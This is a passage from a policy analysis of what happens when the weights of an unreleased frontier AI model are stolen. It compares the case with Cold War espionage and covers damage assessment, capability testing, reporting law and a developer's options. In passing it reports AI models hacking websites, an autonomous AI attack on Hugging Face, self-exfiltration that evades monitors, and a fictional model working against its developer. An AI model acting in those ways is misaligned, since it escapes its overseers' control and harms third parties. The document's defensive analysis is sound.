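The security researchers Andrea and Mauro Gilli think a case like the Tu-4 would be much harder to repeat today. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), they argue that an imitator gains an advantage only under two conditions. It must already have, or be able to acquire easily, the laboratories, factories and skilled people needed to use what it learns (its "absorptive capacity"). The original maker's know-how must also spread quickly. They argue that growing complexity has undermined both.

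A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, while the F-35 has 5.6 million. Small errors also matter more. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil an aircraft's stealth. Having the right information may not be enough to copy a design. A spy ring told the Soviet Union how the US Navy made quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them.

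Much of the know-how is also tacit, which means people learn it from experience and cannot fully write it down. It is spread across large teams, so a thief would not get it by hiring or kidnapping one engineer. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35. Even the original maker can lose this knowledge. The United States needed ten years and over $90 million to make Fogbank, a material for nuclear warheads, again after most of the people who had made it in the 1980s had left.

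Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts to copy foreign weapons. Germany had little experience of building advanced warships, yet within three to five years it matched HMS *Dreadnought*, a revolutionary British battleship of 1906. China began work on a stealth fighter, the J-20, in the late 1990s. Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of American data, including stealth fighter designs, and China could also examine an F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia. The J-20 entered service in 2017, but Gilli and Gilli judge it inferior to the American F-22. China spent about $22 billion on combat aircraft engines from 2010 to 2015. An engine intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015, and three years later engineers reportedly still did not know the main cause.

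Imitation did not make the J-20 very cheap either. Gilli and Gilli cite an estimate of $100 million to $120 million per aircraft, compared with $143 million for an F-22. They put the saving at 14% to 20%, although those prices imply 16% to 30%.

### Replies to the argument

Robert Farley, a specialist in military affairs, objected that China might be behind the United States in stealth but was ahead of everyone else. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the Gillis answered that second place can be worth little when an aircraft must evade the best sensors, because a small defect may reveal it. Their answer is fair for a war between China and the United States but weaker for a war between China and any other country.

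In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority* (Gady, 2019), the Gillis said a more common objection is that a country with enough political will can find a way. They replied that some production methods take years of practice, however much a government wants them. They also said that the engineers and military staff they heard from mostly agreed with them, and that the resistance came largely from political scientists.

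Michael Horowitz, one of the scholars they had criticised, responded in the same journal in *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019). He had earlier warned that military technology could become increasingly "lootable" as it draws more on commercial technology. This matters a lot for AI, which is mostly a commercial technology.

Events since 2019 have partly supported the critics. China now has two models of stealth fighter in service. But Ecklebe still lists unreliable engines among the J-20's problems, and the Gillis claimed that China could not catch up in a fraction of the time and cost, not that it would fail.

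They do not show how long the J-20 would have taken without theft. A programme that took 20 years with stolen designs might have taken 25 without them, and five years is a large saving. Slow progress after a theft shows that the stolen information was not enough, but the information may still have been useful.

### Stolen weights are a finished product

Gilli and Gilli quote a remark by Ashton Carter, a former US defence secretary, and his co-authors that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." Training does write down a model's abilities, as numbers in the weights file. The F-35 data could at best have shown a factory what to make, but N+1's weights file is the product itself, so a thief who copies it doesn't have to know why the numbers are right.

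Copies of a stolen model also cost almost nothing to make. The Soviets needed more aluminium, engines and months of labour for every Tu-4, and more plutonium for a second bomb. A thief needs only another portable drive to make a second copy of N+1, plus more chips to run both copies at once.

Mistakes in running a model are easier and safer to correct than mistakes in building an aircraft. When Kimi K2 failed at most of its tool calls while running on outside software, engineers could change a setting and try again without rebuilding an engine or risking a pilot's life. A model may also remain useful when its settings are slightly off, whereas a small flaw in a stealth fighter's surface can ruin the aircraft.

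The equipment is also less specialised. Gilli and Gilli attribute Germany's success partly to its civilian steel and chemical industries, which could make what warships needed. Similarly, a company that already runs open models has most of what it needs to run a stolen one. The German battleships are therefore a better comparison than the J-20 for someone who only wants to use N+1.

In these respects, stolen weights are more useful than stolen weapon designs. Theft is estimated to have saved the Soviet bomb program one or two years out of five or six, but a similar estimate would be too low for a thief who could run N+1 within weeks.

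The owner might not notice the theft for years, as happened with the bomb plans. The United States knew that the Soviets had its B-29s, but Fuchs did not confess until early 1950, more than four years after the detailed plan reached Beria.

### The next model still has to be built

The Gillis' argument is much stronger for a thief who wants to build N+2. Stealing the weights of N+1 does not give the thief the developer's chips, its records of failed experiments or the judgement of the people who decided what to try next. Even with a perfect copy of N+1, the thief might be no better at training models than before.

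A thief also learns very little from copying a file. To make the bomb, the Soviets had to build reactors, chemical plants and laboratories, which they then used to make better bombs of their own. Building the Tu-4 similarly gave Soviet factories experience that they used in later bombers. Because N+1 is so easy to copy, a thief could have it running and still lack an organisation that can replace it when it becomes outdated.

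That would happen quickly. A bomb design from 1945 was still dangerous in 1955, but a model can lose most of its lead in months, as Mythos Preview did in ordinary programming. Some abilities may stay dangerous for longer, as the bomb design did. If N+1 could help a state make a biological weapon, that help would still be dangerous after a better public model came out.

Unlike a bomb or an airliner, a stolen model that is good at AI research could supply some of the expertise the thief failed to steal. The historical cases offer no evidence of how much this would help.

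### Matching the cases to unreleased models

Each kind of unreleased model resembles a different case, and some matches are loose.

| Unreleased model | Closest case | What is similar | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model awaiting release | B-29 | The thief has a complete, working product | The B-29 was already in service, and each copy took a factory to build |
| Model kept for internal work | Atomic bomb | The owner will not sell it, so a rival must steal it or develop its own | The Soviets got a plan and had to make the plutonium themselves |
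| Variant without safeguards | B-29, loosely | The thief can use it without changing it | A thief with ordinary N+1 could probably make such a variant in days or weeks |
| Early checkpoint | Concorde in 1965 | The original is unfinished, and the thief must complete it by other methods | An early checkpoint already contains months of costly computation |
| Late checkpoint | F-35 in 2007 | The original is in testing and will still change | A late checkpoint may already be good enough to use |

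Stealing the finished N+1 would be more valuable than stealing the B-29 was. The Soviets got a reliable product, but the United States had already been using it in war. With Concorde, the Soviets got information years before the first commercial flight but had to finish the design themselves. Someone who stole N+1 during its exposure window would have a complete product before the public could use it, which none of these earlier thieves managed.

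The Tu-144 illustrates a risk of stealing an early checkpoint. Its designers had an early view of the right general shape, but the engines they supplied were inadequate. A rival that stole a half-trained N+1 and finished training it with its own methods could likewise end up with a model that performed like N+1 on simple tests but failed at long tasks.

A developer's training code, data recipes and experiment logs are an even closer equivalent to the F-35 data, since they are instructions for making a model. The Gillis' evidence from aircraft applies to the theft of these records with few changes. It also suggests why a rival able to train its own models might want both the weights and the records. The rival could use N+1 immediately while it learned how to build the next model.

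## Judging the damage when the stolen model has not been tested

If N+1's developer found signs of a theft, it would have to estimate the harm before it could choose a sensible response. Governments do this after espionage through a damage assessment, in which assessors try to establish what the spies took, who has it now, what they can do with it, and what the owner must change. All of this is harder when the developer has not finished testing the stolen model.

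### The 1999 assessment of Chinese nuclear espionage

In January 1999 a select committee of the US House of Representatives completed a secret report on Chinese spying. The declassified version, *U.S. National Security*, states that China stole design information on America's most advanced thermonuclear weapons. The committee also asked for a damage assessment.

The CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999) explains how the government carried out the assessment. Robert Walpole, an intelligence officer who specialised in nuclear programmes, led a team of analysts from several agencies and weapons designers from the national laboratories. He told them to distinguish what they knew, what they did not know, what they could not know, what they judged from evidence and what they speculated from experience. A panel of outside experts then reviewed the work and agreed with it.

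The government published the main conclusions on 21 April, and the Arms Control Association's *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment* reproduces them. The conclusions answer the first three questions, but with many reservations.

| Question | What the assessors concluded | What they could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| What did China take? | At least basic design information on several modern warheads, including the W88 | The full extent, or whether China had any blueprints |
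| Who has it? | China | Whether China had passed it to other countries |
| What can China do with it? | It "probably accelerated" work on future weapons, and China was more likely to use it to inform its own designs than to copy American ones | How much the spying contributed, compared with China's other sources |

CBS News reported that President Clinton ordered a review of how vulnerable institutions other than the weapons laboratories were to spying.

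The assessors had the original designs, but they did not estimate how many years China had saved. China had also learned from conferences, declassified documents, press leaks and its own research, and the assessors could not tell how much each source had contributed. N+1's developer would face the same problem if a rival's models suddenly improved, because the rival might have stolen N+1, distilled N or found the improvement itself.

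The careful wording did not end the political argument. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, critics accused the administration of reacting slowly and playing down information unfavourable to China and the laboratories. Two weeks before the findings came out, Clinton had said that China had "at best, only marginally increased its deployed nuclear threat" in 15 years. That could be true even if the theft was serious, because the assessors thought the stolen information would mainly help future weapons. But people who are responsible for a loss have a reason to emphasise that the harm has not happened yet. N+1's developer would too, because it could lose customers over a bad finding, so an outside panel would also be useful in its case.

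### What N+1's developer would know

Suppose the developer discovers that an intruder controlled one of its research machines for nine days. Logs show that 200 gigabytes of encrypted data left the machine in that time. The developer cannot read the data, and its size fits several explanations:

- a tenth of the 2-terabyte version of N+1, which would be almost useless on its own
- a fifth of the 1-terabyte version, which would not be much better
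- a complete copy compressed to 125 gigabytes, with 75 gigabytes of code or documents
- something else entirely, such as training data.

The logs might also be incomplete, or nobody might look at them. Mowshowitz points out that during one of Anthropic's evaluations, its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records. A theft could be harder to notice, because these were Anthropic's own models on its own systems and a skilled thief would try to stay hidden.

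Even if the developer is sure that a full copy of the model was stolen, it may not know which version. Kwon and Casper (2026) observe in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies can retrain and branch their internal models continuously, because they have no customers who expect stable versions. The machine may have held four checkpoints of N+1 and overwritten two of them since. If a routine clean-up has deleted the stolen checkpoint, the thief may have the only copy. The developer should therefore stop deleting checkpoints as soon as it suspects a theft. A watermark could identify the version, but only if the developer obtained the stolen file.

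Identifying the attacker also takes time. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #78* that Hugging Face announced an autonomous attack on its systems on 16 July 2026, and that OpenAI revealed days later that its own models were responsible. A foreign intelligence service would not come forward.

Sorted into Walpole's categories, an early assessment of the theft might look like this:

| Category | Entry for N+1 |
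|---|---|
| Know | An intruder controlled the machine for nine days, and 200 gigabytes left it |
| Don't know yet | Which of the four checkpoints the intruder opened |
| Can't know | Whether the thief has given copies to anyone else |
| Judge from evidence | The intruder probably took a full copy, because a compression program ran on the machine shortly before the transfer |
| Speculate from experience | A state was responsible, because a criminal group would have demanded a ransom by now |

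### Testing the same weights afterwards

The developer has one great advantage over the 1999 assessors, who could not examine the weapons that China might build with American information. If N+1's developer has kept the right checkpoint, it has exactly the same weights as the thief and can measure what they do.

The developer also has a head start on the thief. Its inference stack already works, while a thief who took only the weights may need weeks or months to build one. Its helpful-only variant can answer dangerous questions straight away. If the stolen model could be any of four checkpoints, the developer can test all four and plan for the strongest.

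The developer can also imitate the thief. It could compress N+1 to 125 gigabytes, repair the damaged copy with a little training, and test which skills remain. Or it could give a team the weights, some open-source software and a month to make the model as dangerous as possible, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss before publishing it. The developer should test hacking skills first, because software makers can still fix any flaws they hear about before the thief has N+1 running.

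### Why the results are a lower bound

These tests measure the best performance that the developer has managed to get from the weights so far. The thief may find a better method later:

best result with the methods the developer tried ≤ best result with all possible methods

The right-hand side includes everything on the left, so it can't be lower. This applies to what someone could do with the weights, but an unskilled thief might achieve much less. A score can also be too high if the test questions were in N+1's training data.

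One reason for a low score is poor elicitation, meaning the testers did not use the prompts, tools or training that would bring out the model's full ability. Better elicitation can make a large difference. Retraining took gpt-oss from zero to above human experts on biology questions, and software fixes alone more than quadrupled Kimi K2's successful tool calls.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI abilities, cites METR's finding that on certain agentic tasks, the elicitation method changed the results much more than the model version did. A hurried test of N+1 could therefore give a lower score than a careful test of N, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the thief had gained nothing.

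The thief can also train the model further. Extra training raised the Llama model's chemistry score by 62% in the experiment described earlier, and Cognition improved Kimi K3 even though it was already heavily trained. The developer's early tests can't measure the effect of training that the thief does months later, but the developer can try similar training itself.

Some tests also become saturated, meaning that the model is too good for them to measure its full ability. Suppose N solves 47 of 50 tasks and N+1 solves all 50. The developer learns that N+1 can do at least this much, but not how much more it can do.

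Anthropic has had trouble judging the risks even of models that were not stolen. In its August 2026 report, quoted by Axios, the company wrote that it was "less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports" because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured gains in ability. According to ai.rud.is, it still rated the risk from automated research and development as low, but with less confidence.

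METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were already saturated by February, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to judge whether Opus 4.6 could easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. People who use a model every day may notice abilities that a test misses, but 16 employees are a small group with an interest in the answer. If a thief took a checkpoint before anyone had worked with it, the company would have no users to survey.

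The developer's choice of test could decide whether the theft looked serious. Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 was slight on Anthropic's general index but large on its researcher test, so an assessor who saw only the index result would probably expect much less damage from the loss of Model 2 than one who saw the researcher test result. A developer that waits for a theft before it builds harder tests will have to rely on the old ones when it most urgently needs to judge the damage.

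### Choosing a response to two possible levels

Suppose the developer's tests put N+1 at 120 points on the index from the earlier example. The developer thinks there is an 80% chance that the stolen copy will never score higher than that, and a 20% chance that the thief can raise its score to 150. Suppose also that a model that scores 140 can break into well-protected systems without human help.

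The expected level is 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 150 = 126 points, but the stolen model is at either 120 or 150. A developer that planned for 126 would treat the model as safely below 140 and overlook the 150-point possibility, which could do most of the harm. A precautionary response would assume 150 points until there was good evidence against it.

Suppose that the response to the expected level involves watching for misuse and warning a few partners, and costs $20 million. The precautionary response costs $500 million because software makers and operators of critical systems also have to make urgent repairs. The figures below are invented, and each is the cost of the response plus the harm that would still occur, in millions of dollars.

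| | Stolen model stays at 120 (80%) | Stolen model reaches 150 (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the expected level | 20 + 100 = 120 | 20 + 10,000 = 10,020 | 2,100 |
| Precautionary response | 500 + 50 = 550 | 500 + 4,000 = 4,500 | 1,340 |

The precautionary response would waste $430 million four times out of five. It is still the better choice on average, and would be whenever the chance of the higher level is above about 7%.

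More testing might not change this quickly. Suppose the developer spends a month trying to bring out the higher level, with a 60% chance of succeeding if the model can reach it. If the attempt fails, the remaining chance of the higher level is:

(0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) = 9.1%

That is above 7%, so the developer should keep the precautions in place even after a month of reassuring results. A second failure would reduce the chance to 3.8% if the two attempts were independent, but the same team would probably try similar methods and make similar mistakes.

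Doubt about whether a full copy was stolen is a better argument for restraint. If *q* is the probability that it was, the average cost is 20 + 2,080*q* for the cheaper response and 500 + 840*q* for the precautionary one, so the precautionary response is better only when *q* is above about 39%. In the example, the compression program on the intruder's machine might justify the precautionary response, but an unexplained transfer alone might not.

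Precaution also has drawbacks that the table leaves out. Companies that had no part in the theft would bear most of the $500 million cost. If four alarms out of five turned out to be unnecessary, those companies might respond more slowly to the next one.

### What the law requires after a suspected theft

Under the two main American state laws on frontier AI, the developer probably would not have to report the suspected theft until somebody was hurt.

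California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their exfiltration, "that results in death or bodily injury", according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, as amended, contains the same condition. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the governor signed the amended version in March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

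The European Union's rules are much broader. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) lists "the (self-)exfiltration of model weights" as a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone is injured. The code is voluntary, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| | Does theft of weights count without injury? | Normal deadline | Shorter deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
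| California, SB 53 | No | 15 days after discovering the incident | 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough for a reasonable belief that it has | The same as in California |
| EU code of practice | Yes | 5 days after becoming aware of the model's involvement | 2 days if the model's involvement leads to serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |

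The 24-hour deadlines apply only to something that already counts as a critical safety incident, so they do not fill the gap. The value of the stolen model would not make the theft count as one. Both states count harm from a "catastrophic risk", which can include more than $1 billion in property damage, but the frontier model itself must have caused the damage in one of a few ways, such as an unsupervised cyberattack. The text published by the New York State Senate also excludes any fall in the value of a company's shares.

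Both laws make an exception for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. If N+1 tricked its monitors and copied its own weights to an outside server, the developer might have to report the incident before anyone was hurt, though it would not have to if a spy copied the same weights.

New York's original law took another approach. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes a definition under which a compromise of weights could be reportable if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The governor had objected that the bill imposed broad duties without enough detail. A narrower definition spares officials reports of minor incidents, such as an engineer opening the wrong folder, but the state may then learn of a stolen N+1 only after the thief has used it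 to hurt someone, and only if the developer can connect the injury to the model. A hospital hit by a cyberattack would rarely know which model the attackers had used.

The size of the training run matters too. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A common rule of thumb is six calculations per parameter for each token of training text. If N+1 used all of its trillion parameters on each of 20 trillion tokens, pretraining would take:

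6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ calculations

A checkpoint from halfway through training would have taken 0.6 × 10²⁶ calculations, so it might not count as a frontier model even if its theft led to an injury. Both state laws also place extra duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but the duty to report incidents applies regardless of revenue. In New York, a large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations. The EU's compute threshold is lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ calculations, which brings the model under the code's safety and security commitments.

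The code also suits an investigation in which little is certain. A developer that has signed it must report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model had a causal role in the breach. That wording is awkward for an ordinary theft, where the model is stolen but doesn't cause the breach, but the code explicitly mentions exfiltration, which suggests that such a theft counts. In the first report, the developer gives what it knows about the dates, the chain of events, the model involved and any harm, and notes what is still missing. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It could report the loss of N+1 before it knew which checkpoint the intruder had copied, and add the test results later.

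The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Enforcement would still depend heavily on the developer's honesty. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators cannot independently find out which internal models exist or what they can do. A regulator that did not know N+1 existed would be unlikely to ask whether someone had stolen it.

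## What a developer can do after its unreleased model is stolen

N+1's developer has to act before it knows exactly what the thief can do. It could release N+1 sooner, give it to defenders first, or withhold it. It must also decide whether to speed up development of the next model, N+2, whether to stop work until its systems are secure, and whom to tell.

Nobody appears to have published an analysis of these choices for a stolen unreleased model. The closest work, *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), models release decisions mathematically and includes a case where an adversary already has an equivalent model. The other evidence comes from two leaks of weaker models, a programme that gave defenders early access, a Cold War decision about weapons, and a fictional theft. These cases only partly resemble the theft of N+1, so the conclusions about it are inferences.

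### How Meta and Mistral responded to leaks

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to approved researchers. Early in March somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and it quickly spread across the internet, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Meta kept its release strategy, which it said "allows us to balance responsibility and openness", according to Nellis's *Meta will keep releasing AI tools despite leak claims*. In June two US senators asked Meta how it had assessed the risk and what it was changing, according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), from Senator Hawley's office. A month later, Meta published the weights of Llama 2 for almost anyone to download.

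In January 2024 an employee of one of the French company Mistral's early customers leaked a compressed copy of a model that Mistral had trained for them. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, confirmed the leak within days, called the model old and hinted at better ones to come. He suggested that the poster "might consider attribution" rather than demanding that they take the file down.

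Both companies carried on because they had little to lose. Neither model was especially dangerous, and both companies were already sharing models with outsiders. The leaks were also public, so anyone could see and use what had leaked, whereas an intelligence service would keep N+1 to itself.

The LLaMA leak shows one drawback of restricting a model that others already have. *Runaway LLaMA* observed that bad actors would use the leaked copy while conscientious researchers obeyed Meta's rules. A Stanford team that had built a model on LLaMA held back its own weights while it talked to Meta about releasing them.

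### Releasing N+1 sooner

The argument for releasing N+1 early is that the thief already has it. Withholding it from everyone else takes nothing away from the thief and leaves hospitals, software companies and governments to defend themselves with the weaker model, N.

Commey's model shows what this argument leaves out. If a state's abilities are the same whether or not the developer releases the model, release is better when:

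harm that defenders prevent + other benefits − added misuse > discount rate × one-time cost of release

The terms on the left are yearly amounts. Commey wrote this formula to cover the publication of weights, and its one-time cost mainly reflects the fact that published weights can't be taken back. N+1's developer would keep the weights on its own servers and could withdraw the service, so its one-time cost should be lower.

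Added misuse still counts against release after a theft by one state, because the theft does not help criminals who could not have stolen N+1 themselves. A release could help all of them, with only the safeguards to stop them. Commey also compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Controlled access was the best policy in 25.3% of the quarter of combinations where sophisticated adversaries were slowest to get an equivalent model, and in 12.9% of the quarter where they were fastest. The level of misuse by less capable people made a larger difference, with controlled access best in 2.5% of the quarter with the least misuse and 38.2% of the quarter with the most. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions and are not probabilities.

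A release would also let other rivals distil N+1. In the earlier example, a rival that had stolen nothing could rise from 90 points to 110 within two months. The developer, having already lost its lead over one competitor to theft, would give up much of its lead over the rest.

Even the thief could gain from a release. Once N+1 was on sale, they could read the developer's instructions, open an account, and use the model's answers to find faults in their own software. The state's abilities would then differ between the two policies, but Commey's equation requires them to be the same.

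Releasing the model after a theft can therefore do further harm, though it may still do more good than harm if the safeguards are ready. *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (The News International, 2026) reports that many employees at the two companies doubt that their newest internal models can be safely released. A theft would not make such a model any safer to release. If N+1 was a week from launch and its filters had been tested, the developer would have much less reason to delay release.

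### Giving N+1 to defenders first

A developer can give defenders early access to the stolen model without releasing it to everyone, including criminals and rivals. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of release timing, finds that defenders benefit from being ahead of attackers, not from the level of ability that both sides share. In the game it analyzes, early access puts defenders ahead, while releasing a model to everyone or to nobody leaves the two sides level. After a theft, withholding the model would leave defenders behind the thief, whereas early access would at least let them catch up.

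Whether they could get ahead depends on how quickly they turn access into protection. Commey gives a formula for the chance that defenders finish before the adversary has the model and before the public release:

chance = d ÷ (d + a) × (1 − e^(−(d + a)T))

Here *d* is 1 divided by the average time defenders need, *a* is the same for the adversary, and *T* is the length of the early-access period, all in years. The fraction is the chance that defenders beat the adversary, and the part in brackets is the chance that one of them finishes before the public release. For N+1, *a* can stand for the time the thief needs to get the stolen copy running. With six months of early access, the results are:

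| | Thief needs 6 months on average | Thief needs 1 month on average |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders need about 5 months on average | 50% | 17% |
| Defenders need 2 weeks on average | 93% | 68% |

Five months is close to Commey's illustrative baseline. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks on average to patch. That includes writing the fix but not getting everyone to install it, so the true figure for most organisations is probably between two weeks and five months.

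Project Glasswing, the programme behind Mythos Preview's restricted release in April 2026, is the best real example of this approach. Within weeks, Anthropic and about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared large US technology firms that had access with Chinese and Russian firms that did not. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed relative to the others, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, while the number they exploited did not change. Other differences between the firms could explain some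 of this, but the results suggest disclosing many more flaws did not help attackers.

Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, has done much worse. By late May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported a later count by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, in which only 217 of the 37,966 findings on Anthropic's public dashboard in early November were marked as fixed. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 of the 45 reports he received and concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities.

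Garrity's count makes the programme look less useful than it was. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that outsiders can measure only the open-source findings, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix flaws in their own products without announcing them alongside the open-source ones. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure of at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July, based on a survey of some of the partners. A verified flaw may still be unfixed, however, and the companies that fix their own flaws fastest are usually those with the most staff. If N+1's developer wanted to protect open-source software from the thief, it would have to provide engineers as well as the model.

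Early access also favours whoever the developer picks. Mosk notes that it makes software more secure in some countries than in others, and a thief could attack organisations outside the programme. Anthropic took eight weeks to extend Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A developer responding to a theft would not have that long, so it should choose and vet its partners in advance.

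Each additional partner creates another way for the model to leak. Mistral's model leaked through an early customer, and outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor on the day Glasswing began. This risk seems worth taking because partners normally get an account, not the weights.

The approach works better against hacking than against biological threats. A software company can fix a flaw and send the fix to millions of computers, but a laboratory that learned what N+1 could do with a virus might need many months to develop a vaccine.

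### Withholding N+1

The best reason to withhold N+1 is that the developer can still release it later, whereas it cannot undo a release once rivals have distilled the model. This matters most when the developer is unsure that anyone took a full copy. If the 200 gigabytes that left its machine turn out to be training data, an emergency release would have given away a lead the developer still had.

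A state might also use N+1 sparingly to avoid revealing the theft. If so, a release could add widespread misuse to what would otherwise be a few secret operations. But a developer can't count on this restraint. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that thieves do not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that encourage companies to deploy their models safely.

Withholding N+1 works only if defenders can prepare with other tools. Public models are a partial substitute. Anthropic's customers used Opus 4.7, a public model weaker than Mythos Preview, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. But if N+1 can find flaws that no public model can, defenders will not know to fix them until the thief attacks.

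The benefits of withholding the model would fade in any case. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

### Speeding up the next model

A developer that has lost its lead could try to regain it by finishing N+2 sooner. The United States faced a similar choice over the hydrogen bomb. After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers recommended against a crash programme to build one. Some argued that American restraint might set an example, and that existing atomic bombs were enough to deter an attack. Klaus Fuchs confessed to spying on 24 January 1950, and a week later President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue.

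The confession did not start that debate and may have had little effect on Truman's first order. It mattered more in the following weeks, when military leaders, worried about what Fuchs had passed on, asked for an all-out effort, which Truman approved in March.

The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a less powerful bomb that used some fusion, and in November 1955 it tested one similar in design to the American device. The American lead lasted either nine months or three years, depending on which Soviet test one counts, and both countries ended up with far more destructive weapons.

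The approach Fuchs knew from Los Alamos turned out not to work, and he could not steal the successful design because American scientists found it in 1951, when he was in prison. N+1's developer would not have this advantage if the intruder still had access, because the intruder could copy N+2 as well.

Suppose N+2 would score 140 points, 20 more than the stolen N+1, and the developer could finish it in three months by rushing. If the intruder no longer has access, the developer will be 20 points ahead for the other nine months of the year, a total of 180 point-months. If the intruder steals N+2 too, the developer will have no lead. This calculation assumes that the thief makes no progress through its own research.

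- With a 40% chance that the intruder is still inside, rushing is worth 0.6 × 180 = 108 point-months on average.
- If the developer first stops for a month and cuts that chance to 10%, the result is 0.9 × 20 × 8 = 144 point-months.

If a month's pause reduces the chance of a second theft to 10%, it is worthwhile whenever the chance was above 20% beforehand. This calculation understates the case for pausing, because it counts a second theft as no gain when it would give the thief a stronger model, and it leaves out the safety tests that a rushed developer might skip.

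### Stopping to secure the systems

A pause gives the developer time to find out how the intruder got in, replace passwords and keys, rebuild compromised machines, and move the weights somewhere safer. The developer should also preserve the evidence of what the intruder took. A pause is only worthwhile if the developer can fix the weakness before it ends. For example, if a cloud provider's employee copied the weights, a month spent securing the developer's own network would achieve little.

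The main objection is that competitors keep working during the pause. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes how this worry might shape decisions. It is fiction, written by forecasters to show one possible future, so it is not evidence of what would happen. In the scenario, an American company called OpenBrain keeps a model, Agent-2, for internal research. In February 2027, Chinese spies copy Agent-2's weights from about 25 servers in under two hours.

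A monitoring system detects the transfer, and OpenBrain tells the White House, which adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. The president also orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, the Chinese developer, but they do no serious damage. OpenBrain continues its research, and by the following month it has built Agent-3 with the help of thousands of copies of Agent-2.

Acceleration partly works in the story. China does not steal another model's weights, and by August DeepCent's research is only half as fast as OpenBrain's, mainly because DeepCent has fewer chips. But a remaining spy passes on research secrets, including Agent-3's design, for months after the theft. In September, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that the newer Agent-4 is working against the company and asks to stop using it. Opponents of stopping reply that DeepCent is only two months behind.

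Even if a theft does little direct harm, it can make a developer less willing to pause later for an unrelated reason. Pausing soon after the theft may be easier, because the need for better security is then obvious.

### Telling the government and the public

A developer should tell the government as soon as it has good reason to suspect a theft, even where the law does not require a report, because the government can respond in ways the developer cannot. Intelligence agencies may be able to identify the thief, and officials can warn the operators of power grids and hospitals. This assumes that the government has people who understand the report and can act on it. A developer may also worry about losing control of its project or, as in *AI 2027*, about setting off retaliation that raises tensions without recovering anything.

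Telling the public about the theft would let people prepare for the danger. However, the thief would also learn that the developer has noticed, which could end an investigation or prompt the thief to use N+1 before defences improve. The announcement might also lead other attackers to try to exploit the same weakness.

When researchers find a flaw in software, they usually compromise by telling its makers privately and publishing the flaw after 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix. N+1's developer could likewise tell the government and major software companies immediately, and the public when the most important fixes were ready. A fixed 90-day delay would be too long if the thief were already running N+1.

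### Choosing a response for N+1

The best combination of responses depends on how soon the thief can use the model. The figures below are invented and cover the first year after the theft.

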